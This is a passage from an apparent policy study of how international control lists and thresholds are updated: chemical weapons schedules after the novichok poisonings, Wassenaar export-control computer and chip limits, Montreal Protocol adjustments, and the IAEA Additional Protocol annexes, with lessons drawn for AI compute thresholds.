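Libya prompted another change. The convention let states convert former chemical weapons factories to peaceful uses, but they had to finish by 29 April 2003. Libya joined the following year and wanted to convert its factory at Rabta. Javits reported in a published American diplomatic cable (*Cablegate*) that the Council unanimously recommended a change at its session of 12–15 October 2004. The change was in force by January 2005 and applied to any state that joined late (OPCW 2005), so the Council must have recommended a shorter wait than the usual 180 days. The procedure can be this fast when everyone agrees, and in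 this case everyone had a reason to keep a new member cooperative.

### Novichok

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed which chemical it was, without calling it a novichok. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June led to a woman's death.

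The poisonings were already illegal under the general purpose criterion, but the chemical was not on any schedule. Claims about novichoks had circulated publicly for years. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the claims in 2011, but no information was then available to verify them, according to Kelle, who worked at the organisation from 2013 to 2019.

Guatemala raised the possibility of using Article XV on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General prepare changes to the schedules. But only a party can make a formal proposal, and none did until the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted one on 16 October, more than seven months after the attack. The strict deadlines in Article XV don't cover this first stage. Allowing the treaty's expert staff to propose changes might have saved some of that time.

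The joint proposal would add two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. An entry of this kind describes a basic molecular structure and lets some of its parts vary. In Kelle's calculation, four positions can hold chains of up to ten carbon atoms, and there are 879 possible chains if rings are left out. Two of the positions can also hold a hydrogen atom, which gives each of them 880 options. The other two form a pair whose order doesn't matter, so they have 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 combinations. The total is

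880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>,

or about 300 billion structures. The breadth was deliberate, since a narrow entry would have let a weapons maker avoid the list by lengthening a chain.

Russia argued that some of these molecules might not be very toxic and that two families might not be enough. On 29 November it proposed five groups. The first two overlapped with the joint proposal but covered only seven molecules in total. The others were a single related compound, a set of carbamates described in US Army patents from the 1980s, and fourteen chemicals called formaldoximes. Both proposals included the chemical used in Salisbury, so the disagreement was about how much else to list.

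The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. The Russian proposal put five groups of chemicals in a single package, so the Director-General's conclusion that the formaldoximes did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1 affected all five. The package failed in a Council vote on 25 February.

Kelle describes the February vote as a rejection, but the Conference's later decision, in OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), refers only to the "outcome" of the meeting. The difference could matter because Article XV provides for the Council to recommend adopting or rejecting a proposal, but does not cover cases where it can't agree on either. A new treaty could easily fill this gap by sending such proposals to the full conference.

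On 9 April 2019, 85 days after the January recommendation, Russia objected to the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the outcome on the Russian proposal. The two proposals therefore went to the Conference together.

| Step | Time allowed by Article XV | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | None set | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
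| Council's decision | 90 days from receipt | Recommended on 14 January 2019 | Not adopted on 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | 90 days from receipt of the recommendation | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Conference's decision | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| Notification of approval | None set | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
| Entry into force | 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

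The joint proposal took 600 days from submission to entry into force. Without an objection, it would have passed in mid-April 2019 and taken effect around October, about twelve months after submission. The objection added roughly eight months, nearly all of which the parties spent waiting for the annual Conference.

The delay probably did little harm, since using a novichok as a weapon was illegal throughout. A similar delay would be more serious under a treaty that bans only what its list or threshold covers, because anything the update added would stay legal until the change took effect.

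### The bargain

Russia, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands held consultations in the summer of 2019. Russia wanted to merge the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. On 24 September Russia submitted a revised version without the formaldoximes. That removed the main technical objection, and the United States and Britain responded positively.

On 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. No delegation asked to speak, and the daily report for the CWC Coalition describes spontaneous applause. China Daily quoted Fernando Arias, then Director-General, as calling it the first change to the Annex on Chemicals in the convention's history.

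The sponsors kept the full breadth of their two families. Russia gained two more entries, one for the single related compound and one for the carbamates from the American patents. The joint proposal already covered Russia's first two groups, so they added only example chemicals to the list. The carbamates have no known connection with novichoks, but listing them let Russia show that the changes were not aimed only at Soviet research.

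Keeping the decisions separate also meant that the two sides didn't have to agree on how to describe the poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury, or whether to mention them. The joint decision, in OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), mentions them, while the Russian one does not. Neither contains the word "novichok" or blames any state.

The voting rule gave Russia a reason to settle. The result of the budget vote a day later suggests that the sponsors could probably have won a two-thirds majority for their proposal too. The proposal would then have bound Russia, and the Russian entries might have failed. But the sponsors also had reasons to avoid a vote. The June 2018 decision on identifying attackers had left a good deal of bitterness, and a new list is easier to enforce if the country most likely to dispute it has agreed to it.

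The case is encouraging for this kind of procedure, but it was easier than it looks, because Russia had called for changes to the schedules in April 2018 and never publicly opposed listing the Salisbury chemical. The parties have not yet used Article XV on a chemical that a powerful state wants to keep off the list altogether. If they did, a two-thirds vote could still change the list, but the outvoted state might ignore the change.

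### Getting the change into national law

The new entries bound all the parties on 7 June 2020, but companies and laboratories usually follow national law. In its guidance, the OPCW told governments to review their legislation and amend it through their own constitutional processes. The convention had no specific rules for declarations after a change to the schedules, so the OPCW's staff derived deadlines from the rules for existing and new facilities. A site that was already working with one of the newly listed chemicals could continue, but if it planned to do so in 2021, its government had to declare it by 2 October 2020.

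Canada sponsored the joint proposal, but the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) records the changes as in force for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after the date that applied to all parties. Article XV gives no state a right to a later date. The Canadian date most likely reflects domestic procedure rather than reluctance, but it shows that ratification can persist in national practice even when the treaty does not require it.

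The saxitoxin change had followed the same pattern. Finland timed its new law to start on the day the change entered into force, and was the first party to report such a law. Several others were still amending their legislation in 2000, according to OPCW (2000). Germany took longer still. *Drucksache 255/03* (2003), a paper from the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, contains an ordinance on the change more than three years after the change took effect. These delays were mostly an inconvenience, because the change relaxed a rule.

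### The list since 2020

In August 2020, less than three months after the changes took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another nerve agent. The OPCW found that it was not on any schedule, even though the new list covered hundreds of billions of molecules and the agent's structure combined features of two of the new entries. Kelle concludes that no list can ever be complete and recommends that the parties reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion.

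No formal proposal to change the schedules has come to light since then. In the next prominent case, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded in 2026 that Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Epibatidine is not on the schedules.

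Britain's response concentrated on detection. In October 2026 it backed a network of laboratories to identify biological toxins and called on states to update the convention's verification system, including through a review conference in 2028 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). For a poisoning with a tiny dose, better detection may be more useful than another entry on the list, because a poison used to kill is already a chemical weapon and investigators first have to find it in the victim's body.

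## Consensus lists without a treaty: the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that control exports of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It is not based on a treaty, so it has no amendment clause and its members have nothing to ratify. Each year the members' experts revise two shared lists of controlled goods. The members approve the changes by consensus, and each state then enacts them under its own law.

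Supporters of this approach think that sensitive technology changes too fast, and divides governments too much, for a binding treaty. Engineers can adjust a threshold every year, and no government has to enforce a limit it didn't agree to. Each state in effect consents twice, first at the meeting and then when it writes the change into its own regulations. Because exporters only have to follow those national regulations, the second step also avoids the problem in the American pesticide case, where a court refused to treat an international decision as law. But any member can block a change for all the others.

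### Members and the yearly cycle

The Arrangement began in 1996 with 33 founding states, according to the head of its secretariat (Molnár, *General Debate Statement*, 2026). It replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee through which Western governments had restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. Its members include the United States, Japan, India, nearly all of the European Union, and both Russia and Ukraine (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025), but not China.

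The plenary of all members governs the arrangement and normally meets once a year, usually in December, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. Members propose changes during the year, and an Experts Group discusses them. The plenary approves only proposals that achieve consensus, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). A single government can therefore block a proposal for as long as it objects, without needing allies, a share of world tonnage or a public vote.

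Most of the proposals are small and depend on knowledge of a particular market. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) gives examples. The members dropped certain silicone fluids from the list because countries outside the group had learned to make them. They also stopped controlling data on four industrial processes that companies now used to make golf clubs and cars. The control on those processes had not changed since 1996, so the members evidently don't look closely at every entry in each yearly review.

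Governments outside the group can use the lists too. Molnár calls them a "public good" and reports regular discussions with 45 partner countries. A non-member that copies the lists benefits from the experts' work but has no say in what the lists contain.

### From the plenary to national law

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enacts the changes by issuing a rule. Members have agreed to act as soon as possible after the plenary, but the time varies a good deal. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) put the December 2010 changes into effect on 20 May 2011, about five months later. The December 2017 changes took more than ten months, according to its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018).

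The agency does not have to give the public advance notice or a chance to comment, because the rules concern military and foreign affairs. Congress has a larger role, though no vote, when the members raise the limit on computer speed. A 1997 statute requires the president to send Congress a report justifying the new level and then wait 60 days before it applies to exports to a group of countries that has included China, Russia and India.

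That extra step once caused a long delay. The members doubled the computer limit in December 2009. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) enacted many of that year's other changes in September 2010 but left the computer limit for later, because the president had not yet sent Congress his report. He sent it on 7 February 2011. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011) raised the limit on 24 June, eighteen months after the plenary. A month earlier, the agency had already enacted changes that the members agreed in 2010. The 60-day wait accounts for only a small part of the delay, since most of it came before Congress received the report.

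The European Union has a more regular procedure. The European Commission updates Annex I of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which lists the goods that need an export licence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then each have two months to object and can extend that by two more. This is tacit acceptance again, but here a legislature receives the text and accepts it by not objecting.

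On 14 September 2026, the Commission adopted the update that included the December 2025 changes (Mondaq, *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The update took effect on 20 November, eleven and a half months after the plenary (National Law Review, *EU export control list update*, 2026). The Commission spent nine of those months preparing it. Norway, which belongs to the Arrangement but not to the EU, copies the EU list afterwards. So for much of a year, an exporter in one member state may need a licence for something that a competitor in another can ship without one.

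### Limits on computer speed

The Arrangement's limits on computers are the closest precedent for an AI compute threshold. They are based on a computer's speed rather than the total operations it performs, and exceeding them triggers a licence requirement rather than a ban. But like a compute threshold, they use a number as a proxy for danger, and that number soon goes out of date.

Governments first used composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The American limit rose from 260 MTOPS to 2,000 in 1998, and later to 6,500. In 2005 the members switched to adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second.

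| Members agreed | Change in the limit | In force in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS | March 2002 |
| December 2005 | New formula, 0.75 WT | April 2006 |
| December 2009 | 0.75 to 1.5 WT | June 2011 |
| December 2021 | 29 to 70 WT | March 2023 |

The limit also rose several times between 1.5 and 29 WT. The 2012 rule enacted an increase agreed at the December 2011 plenary. Two more increases came from the plenaries of December 2013 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014) and December 2015 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016).

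The reasons for the changes were similar. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) attributed the increase to 28,000 MTOPS to rapid technological advances and doubts about what governments could still control. The 2009 increase was meant to lift controls on older computers while keeping them on the leading ones.

The 0.75 WT level came from a broader assessment by the American government. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials considered which machines the Defense and Energy departments bought and used, which ones governments could still control, and what other countries could build for themselves. Chinese engineers had already reached the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, by connecting large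 numbers of ordinary processors. Requiring licences for machines of that speed would have reduced exporters' sales without preventing China from having them. The members also set a lower limit of 0.04 WT for computer software and technology, using manufacturers' forecasts of the chips they would be making by the end of 2007.

By 2021, companies in some member states were making business servers with 32 processors that came close to the 29 WT threshold and would probably exceed it with the next generation of chips. Banks, hospitals and fraud investigators wanted more of these servers. The members raised the threshold to 70 WT to leave room for a few years' growth. The American agency expected the increase not to change the number of licence applications, because it only kept pace with the technology.

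In each of these cases, computers at the old limit had become common, which made controlling them pointless or expensive. Officials did not argue that these computers had become harmless. A machine that could help design a weapon in 2005 could still do so in 2021, but by then its buyer no longer needed a licence under this limit.

### How the rises compare with the growth in speed

The American limit rose about 108-fold, from 260 MTOPS in 1998 to 28,000 in March 2002. Computers did not improve nearly that fast, so part of the increase must have been either overdue or a real loosening of the policy.

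The later limit grew more slowly. It rose about 93-fold, from 0.75 WT in 2005 to 70 WT in 2021, doubling about every two and a half years. Over the same period, the fastest computer in the Top500 became nearly 1,600 times as fast, going from about 280 teraflops to about 442,000, and the machine in 500th place improved about a thousandfold. The Top500 uses a standard test rather than the weighted formula, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap in growth is far too large to be explained by the different measures.

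The members were therefore raising the limit to keep pace with ordinary commercial servers and letting the fastest machines move further above it. This made sense for export control, because licensing a few supercomputers is much less work than licensing every bank's database server. An AI treaty could not copy the method so easily, because if its drafters raised a threshold whenever training runs of that size became common, they would permit whatever those runs could produce.

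Every recorded change to the threshold under each formula was an increase, and exporters in most member states had reason to want one. A government that blocked an increase would have burdened its own industry along with everyone else's. This history is good evidence that rivals can regularly relax a threshold by consensus, but it includes no case in which they tightened one. This matters for AI because a threshold on training compute, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, may have to come down as training methods improve.

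### Why the members replaced the formula

By the early 2000s the old measure, composite theoretical performance, had become a poor way to rank computers. Military users particularly valued vector computers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. The measure did not distinguish properly between these expensive machines and a collection of cheap processors, and it arguably understated the vector machines' performance.

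It also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary chips could by then do very quickly for video and sound. This could make a cheap system appear up to twice as good at scientific work as it was. Raising the limit would not have helped, because it would also have released the vector machines from control.

Adjusted peak performance counts only operations on 64-bit numbers, the precision that scientific work usually needs. It multiplies each processor's peak speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if it is not, and then adds up the results:

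APP = 0.9 × (vector teraflops) + 0.3 × (other teraflops).

An ordinary machine with 100 processors, each capable of 25 billion operations per second, has a peak speed of 2.5 teraflops. Its adjusted performance is 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 WT, which was the 2005 limit. A vector machine reaches the same limit at about 0.83 teraflops. The agency admitted that the weight of 0.3 was a rough approximation, based on how the two types performed on a range of real tasks.

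People had been suggesting alternatives since 1999. Some wanted just to count processors, and others wanted to include memory or the speed of the connections between processors. Each idea was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The United States reviewed the matter in 2004 and proposed the 0.75 WT level in April 2005, and the plenary agreed that December. The negotiation took about eight months, but officials had already spent at least five years using the old formula while knowing of options that were better in principle.

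Old numbers also remained in some provisions after the main limit changed. One American regulation exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special licence review. The exemption served no purpose once the main limit reached 2,000 in 1998, but the agency repeatedly overlooked it and did not address it until 2006. The same mistake could occur with any threshold that drafters copy into several clauses.

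The new formula, adjusted peak performance, has also become outdated because it doesn't count arithmetic on short numbers, which AI developers use for most of their model training. Officials removed these operations in 2005 because they inflated the score, but governments now want to count them more than any others.

### The list since Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Before 2022, members could still agree by consensus on new controls on advanced technology. COVID restrictions prevented a regular plenary between 2019 and 2022, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). But all the members, including Russia, agreed on a set of changes in December 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The changes included four additions that the United States classed as emerging or foundational technologies, among them software for designing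 the most advanced transistors.

Since then Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the list, according to *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), an article by the American law firm Akin. The European Commission was more careful in a January 2024 white paper, which referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. The members negotiate in private, so outsiders can't see who objected to what.

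Russia would have had a strong motive to block new Wassenaar entries. A new entry normally goes into Annex I, and EU sanctions generally forbid companies to sell Russia anything on that list.

The published results are consistent with the accusation. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) describes the list updates from the plenary of 4–5 December 2024 in general terms. The statement on the December 2025 plenary is more specific. Members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. The EU update that enacted the year's changes raised the general power limit for one kind of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts.

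These changes are useful, and it is an achievement that members on opposing sides of a war agreed on them. But the statement does not mention quantum computers or advanced chips, for which many members were writing their own controls.

The Australia Group, which keeps lists of chemical and biological items, also works by consensus, but Russia is not a member. The group tightened its control on machines that build DNA in changes that reached the EU list in 2026. The control now covers machines that can make continuous chains of more than 500 bases, down from 1,500. This suggests that consensus alone was not what stopped Wassenaar from adding controls, though one example from a different field can't prove that Russia's membership makes the difference.

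The next regular plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea as chair, and would mark the Arrangement's 30th anniversary. We found no published result from that meeting.

### Controls outside the consensus

The shared lists are a minimum, so a member can control more than they require. After the members took some software and technology for aircraft controls off the list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) kept these items under American controls. Such measures used to be exceptions, but since 2022 they have covered much of the most important new technology.

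Several countries, including Britain, France and Canada, had introduced closely matching controls on quantum computers by mid-2024. The United States followed that September and made licensing easier for countries with equivalent controls. The similarity suggests that officials had negotiated the text together, although no international body had adopted it.

The EU first had to overcome a legal obstacle, because changes to Annex I, its control list, must reflect commitments that the member states have accepted under international regimes or treaties. A veto at Wassenaar therefore kept an item off the EU list as well. The Commission proposed that the member states accept commitments outside the regimes' consensus decisions, so that it could then enact those commitments. The member states did so on 23 May 2025, and that year's update added a "500 series" of EU-only entries, including quantum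 computers and very powerful chips.

The member states accepted a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026, and the November 2026 list extended the series further into chipmaking. The series now covers, for example, some of the equipment that coats and inspects materials for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns. The same update removed a control on technology for quantum computers but kept the computers themselves on the list, so the EU can evidently loosen its own entries as well as add to them.

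This solution is clever, but it stretches the requirement for an international commitment. That requirement tied the EU's list to what a wider group of suppliers, including some of Europe's rivals, had agreed. A commitment among the EU's own members gives an exporter much less assurance that foreign competitors will face the same rule. The Parliament and the Council could still have objected.

### Total processing performance

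The most important AI-related thresholds outside the consensus apply to chips. They use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which suits AI better than adjusted peak performance because it counts arithmetic on short numbers. To calculate it, multiply a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of

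300 × 16 = 4,800.

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export chips to China if the chips reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The chip company Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 the US government removed the condition on connection speed.

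The 2023 rule also added a second measure, performance density, which divides a chip's TPP by the area of its advanced circuitry in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have supplied several small chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, for a customer to use together. The rule's strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

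So a single government could fix a faulty measure in a year, but the Wassenaar members had discussed alternatives to theirs since 1999 and did not agree on one until 2005. The single government's fix, however, applied only to exports under American law.

The EU chose different numbers. Its 2025 list covers chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. The 2026 list adds chips designed for data centres that have a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The 1,600 and 5.92 thresholds match the American ones, so the Commission probably took them from there.

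Suppose the chip in the example has an area of 800 square millimetres, which makes it similar to the A100. Its performance density is 4,800 / 800 = 6. The United States has required a licence to send such a chip to China since its 2023 rule. The EU's 2025 list did not cover the chip, because 4,800 is below the list's threshold of 6,000, but the November 2026 list does if the chip is meant for data centres. The two sets of rules have moved closer together, after a period in which the United States controlled a chip that the EU did not.

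### Whether rivals at one table are worth a veto

The best argument for consensus is that the Arrangement is not a treaty. If a majority could add an item to the list, an outvoted member could leave it out of its own law, and nobody could take that member to court. Consensus at least means every member government has publicly accepted each entry. Export controls also fail easily when a supplier stays outside them, because buyers go to that supplier and the companies that obeyed the rule lose the sale.

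Its defenders can add that the veto does less harm here than it would in a treaty. The states that wanted controls on quantum computers introduced them without Russia, while work on lasers and sensors continued with Russia taking part. If the others had pressed Russia to agree, it might have left, and they would have lost the exchange of information on arms transfers that comes with its membership.

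Critics reply that a state that is a main target of export controls should not decide what goes on the list. Akin's article describes the result as fragmentation, with participating countries applying different controls. This probably hurts smaller governments most, because they lack the engineers to write their own lists and relied on the shared one. The parallel controls also have no common yearly review to keep their thresholds consistent.

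An obvious compromise would be to let a large majority add an entry and let any member that objects decline to apply it. CITES works roughly this way. Russia would be no more likely to enforce a chip control than it is now, but the other 41 members would share the same text and threshold. Adopting this rule would require consensus, however, so Russia could block it too.

The value of an objector's cooperation depends on what it sells. Russia makes few advanced chips, so the other members could control them without its cooperation and lose little. China makes many more, and it has never been a member. If controls on AI chips left out a major producer, buyers could get around them from the start, so a text which that producer accepted might be more useful even if it took longer to agree.

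## Decisions that bind every party at once: the ozone treaty and nuclear safeguards

Other states could control advanced chips without Russia, but protecting the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, requires nearly every country to cooperate. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans, do the same damage to the ozone layer wherever they escape. If one country could opt out of a limit, factories could move there and supply the rest of the world, and other governments would hesitate to restrict their own companies.

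Some treaties therefore let a qualified majority, or a board advised by experts, make decisions that bind every party. Supporters justify this by the consent each state gave when it joined, so the limits on this power matter as much as the majority needed to use it.

### How the parties adjust a limit

The main example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the production and consumption of gases that destroy ozone. Expert panels assess its controls at least every four years, considering factors such as the state of the ozone layer and the cost of substitutes. The parties must base any adjustment on these assessments. Article 2(9) sets out the steps for making an adjustment, and the UN Environment Programme's *Article 2* has the current text.

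The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The United Nations then notifies the parties, and the adjustment binds all of them six months later unless the decision sets another date.

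The original voting rule, in the 1987 text of UNEP's *Article 2*, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled gases, which gave the biggest consumers a joint veto. The parties replaced this requirement with the double majority in 1990, when they wanted more developing countries to join.

The double majority now protects developed countries more than developing ones. Suppose 150 developing and 50 developed countries all vote, which is roughly the present balance. An adjustment needs 134 votes. At most 50 can come from developed countries, so at least 84 must come from developing countries, which is already a majority of that group. Requiring a separate majority of developing countries therefore gives them no extra protection, while 25 developed countries can block an adjustment. The requirement mattered more to developing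 countries in 1990, because few of them had joined.

The 1987 text also made the stricter limit the default. A 50% cut in CFCs would apply from July 1998 unless two thirds of the voting parties, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

The parties soon went much further, adjusting the schedule in 1990 so that developed countries would phase out CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Other adjustments were small. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, from 1995, replaces "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula that capped another group of gases.

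UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, and the parties appear to have adopted all of them by consensus. The list uses the word "agreed", which could also describe a majority vote, but legal commentary generally treats the adjustments as consensus decisions, and there is no known record of a vote. The majority rule may still have pushed reluctant governments to settle, as the chemical weapons rule probably did with Russia, but the bargaining was mostly private, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

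### Why a new gas needs an amendment

The parties can adjust how much of a listed gas countries may produce or consume, and when the limits apply. They can also adjust the factors that convert tonnes of different gases into a common measure of harm. To add a gas, they must amend the protocol under the rules of its parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. A two-thirds majority can adopt the amendment, but it binds only the states that ratify it.

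This line was less clear in 1987. Under the original text, new gases went through the parent treaty's procedure, but a decision to add one would "become effective" once two thirds of the voting parties had accepted it. A government could have read that as letting a majority impose controls on a new gas. The parties removed the sentence in the London Amendment of 1990, which UNEP's *Annex II* (1990) reproduces.

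Drawing the line there makes sense because a government that accepts controls on a gas knows that an adjustment can, at worst, require an early phase-out, and it can ask its own industry what that would cost. It has no way to make the same estimate for a gas that nobody has yet proposed controlling, which may support a different industry.

At four meetings the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment, which allows a direct comparison of the two procedures.

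| Meeting | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 10 August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 14 June 1994 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 4 June 1998 | 10 November 1999 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 28 July 2000 | 25 February 2002 |

The adjustments took eight to ten months to enter into force, and the amendments took about 19 to 27 months. Paperwork accounts for part of the wait for an adjustment. The parties adopted one set on 7 December 1995, and it entered into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). The six-month waiting period ran from a notice sent in February.

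Each of the four amendments needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, a number that did not grow with membership, yet all four took effect later than the dates set in their texts. Even then, they bound only the states that had ratified them. It took until about 2014 for every party to ratify all four.

### The 2007 acceleration and the Kigali Amendment

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs in many air conditioners and foams. They damage ozone less than CFCs but still damage it, so the parties controlled them by amendment in the 1990s, with distant deadlines. On 21 September 2007, the parties brought those deadlines forward by adjustment.

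| | Earlier schedule | Schedule after 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, cut by 2010 | 65% | 75% |
| Developed countries, phase-out | 99.5% by 2020, the rest by 2030 | 2020, with 0.5% for servicing old equipment until 2030 |
| Developing countries, freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Developing countries, steps before phase-out | None | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 |
| Developing countries, phase-out | 2040 | 2030, with an average of 2.5% for servicing until 2040 |

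The new schedule entered into force on 14 May 2008, less than eight months after its adoption. Developing countries now had to phase out an industry's main product ten years sooner, yet no parliament had to approve this as a treaty change.

Even this adjustment did not bind every state in every respect, because an adjustment can only change a duty that a state already has. Until 2010, China, the largest producer of HCFCs, had not accepted the amendment that limited their production. It had already accepted the limits on consumption, so the adjustment applied to those.

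An adjustment can also loosen a limit. In 2018 the parties let developed countries use part of their small remaining allowance for existing fire protection equipment, rocket engine manufacture and treatments for burns.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the HCFCs, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. They were not on the protocol's lists, so the parties needed an amendment to limit them. Governments first proposed one in 2009, and the parties adopted one in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. Developed countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80% by 2045, while a smaller group, including India and the Gulf states, has until 2047 to cut them by 85%.

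The Kigali Amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, the earliest date its text allowed, but it bound only the states that had ratified it. China and India ratified it in 2021, and the United States did in October 2022, after the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27. By 2024 about 160 of the 198 parties had joined. Negotiations before adoption took seven years, mostly because the parties disagreed over substance, so the procedure explains only part of the delay.

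The parties added HFCs to the protocol by amendment and can now tighten the limits on them by adjustment. According to the text published by the Government of Canada, the amendment also lets the parties adjust the gases' global warming potentials, which are used to convert an amount of each gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. These factors determine how much of each gas fits under a limit that covers several gases together, so changing one factor can affect some producers more than others.

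### The nuclear annexes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has an even simpler procedure. Its Board of Governors has only 35 members, as Reuters notes in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*, but it can change the duties of far more states. This power comes from the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a standard text that states adopt individually to give inspectors more information and access. The IAEA drew it up after discovering Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

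The protocol's first annex lists 15 activities, such as making tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Governments must report each year where these activities take place and on what scale. The second lists nuclear equipment and materials, and governments must report exports of these every quarter. Neither annex bans anything. IAEA analysts compare the reports with each other and with trade data to find activities that governments have not declared.

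Under Article 16.b, the Board may amend either annex on the advice of an expert working group, and the change takes effect four months after the Board adopts it. The annexes of all the individual protocols then update automatically (Mayhew, 2023). Under the IAEA's statute, most Board decisions need only a simple majority, so 18 votes could in theory change the reporting duties of more than 130 states.

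*Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) reports that some negotiators in 1996 wanted changes to need approval from the General Conference of all members, or from each state bound by a protocol, as well as from the Board. Others feared that this would be too cumbersome. Belgium proposed the compromise, a working group that any IAEA member could join. States without a seat on the Board can therefore send an expert, although only the Board votes. This matters especially for states that cannot have a seat because they belong to none of the regional groups. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (VCDNP, 2026) puts their number at 12.

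The Board has apparently never used its power to amend the annexes. According to Goodman and Stern, nobody formally proposed an amendment in the 26 years to 2023. No later amendment has come to light. The second annex came from a 1994 export control list that suppliers have since revised more than a dozen times. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) describes several gaps in the annexes, including equipment for electrorefining, a way of reprocessing spent fuel. The negotiators also could not agree on tritium, a gas used in advanced nuclear weapons, so they left it off the first annex, expecting that the Board could return to the question.

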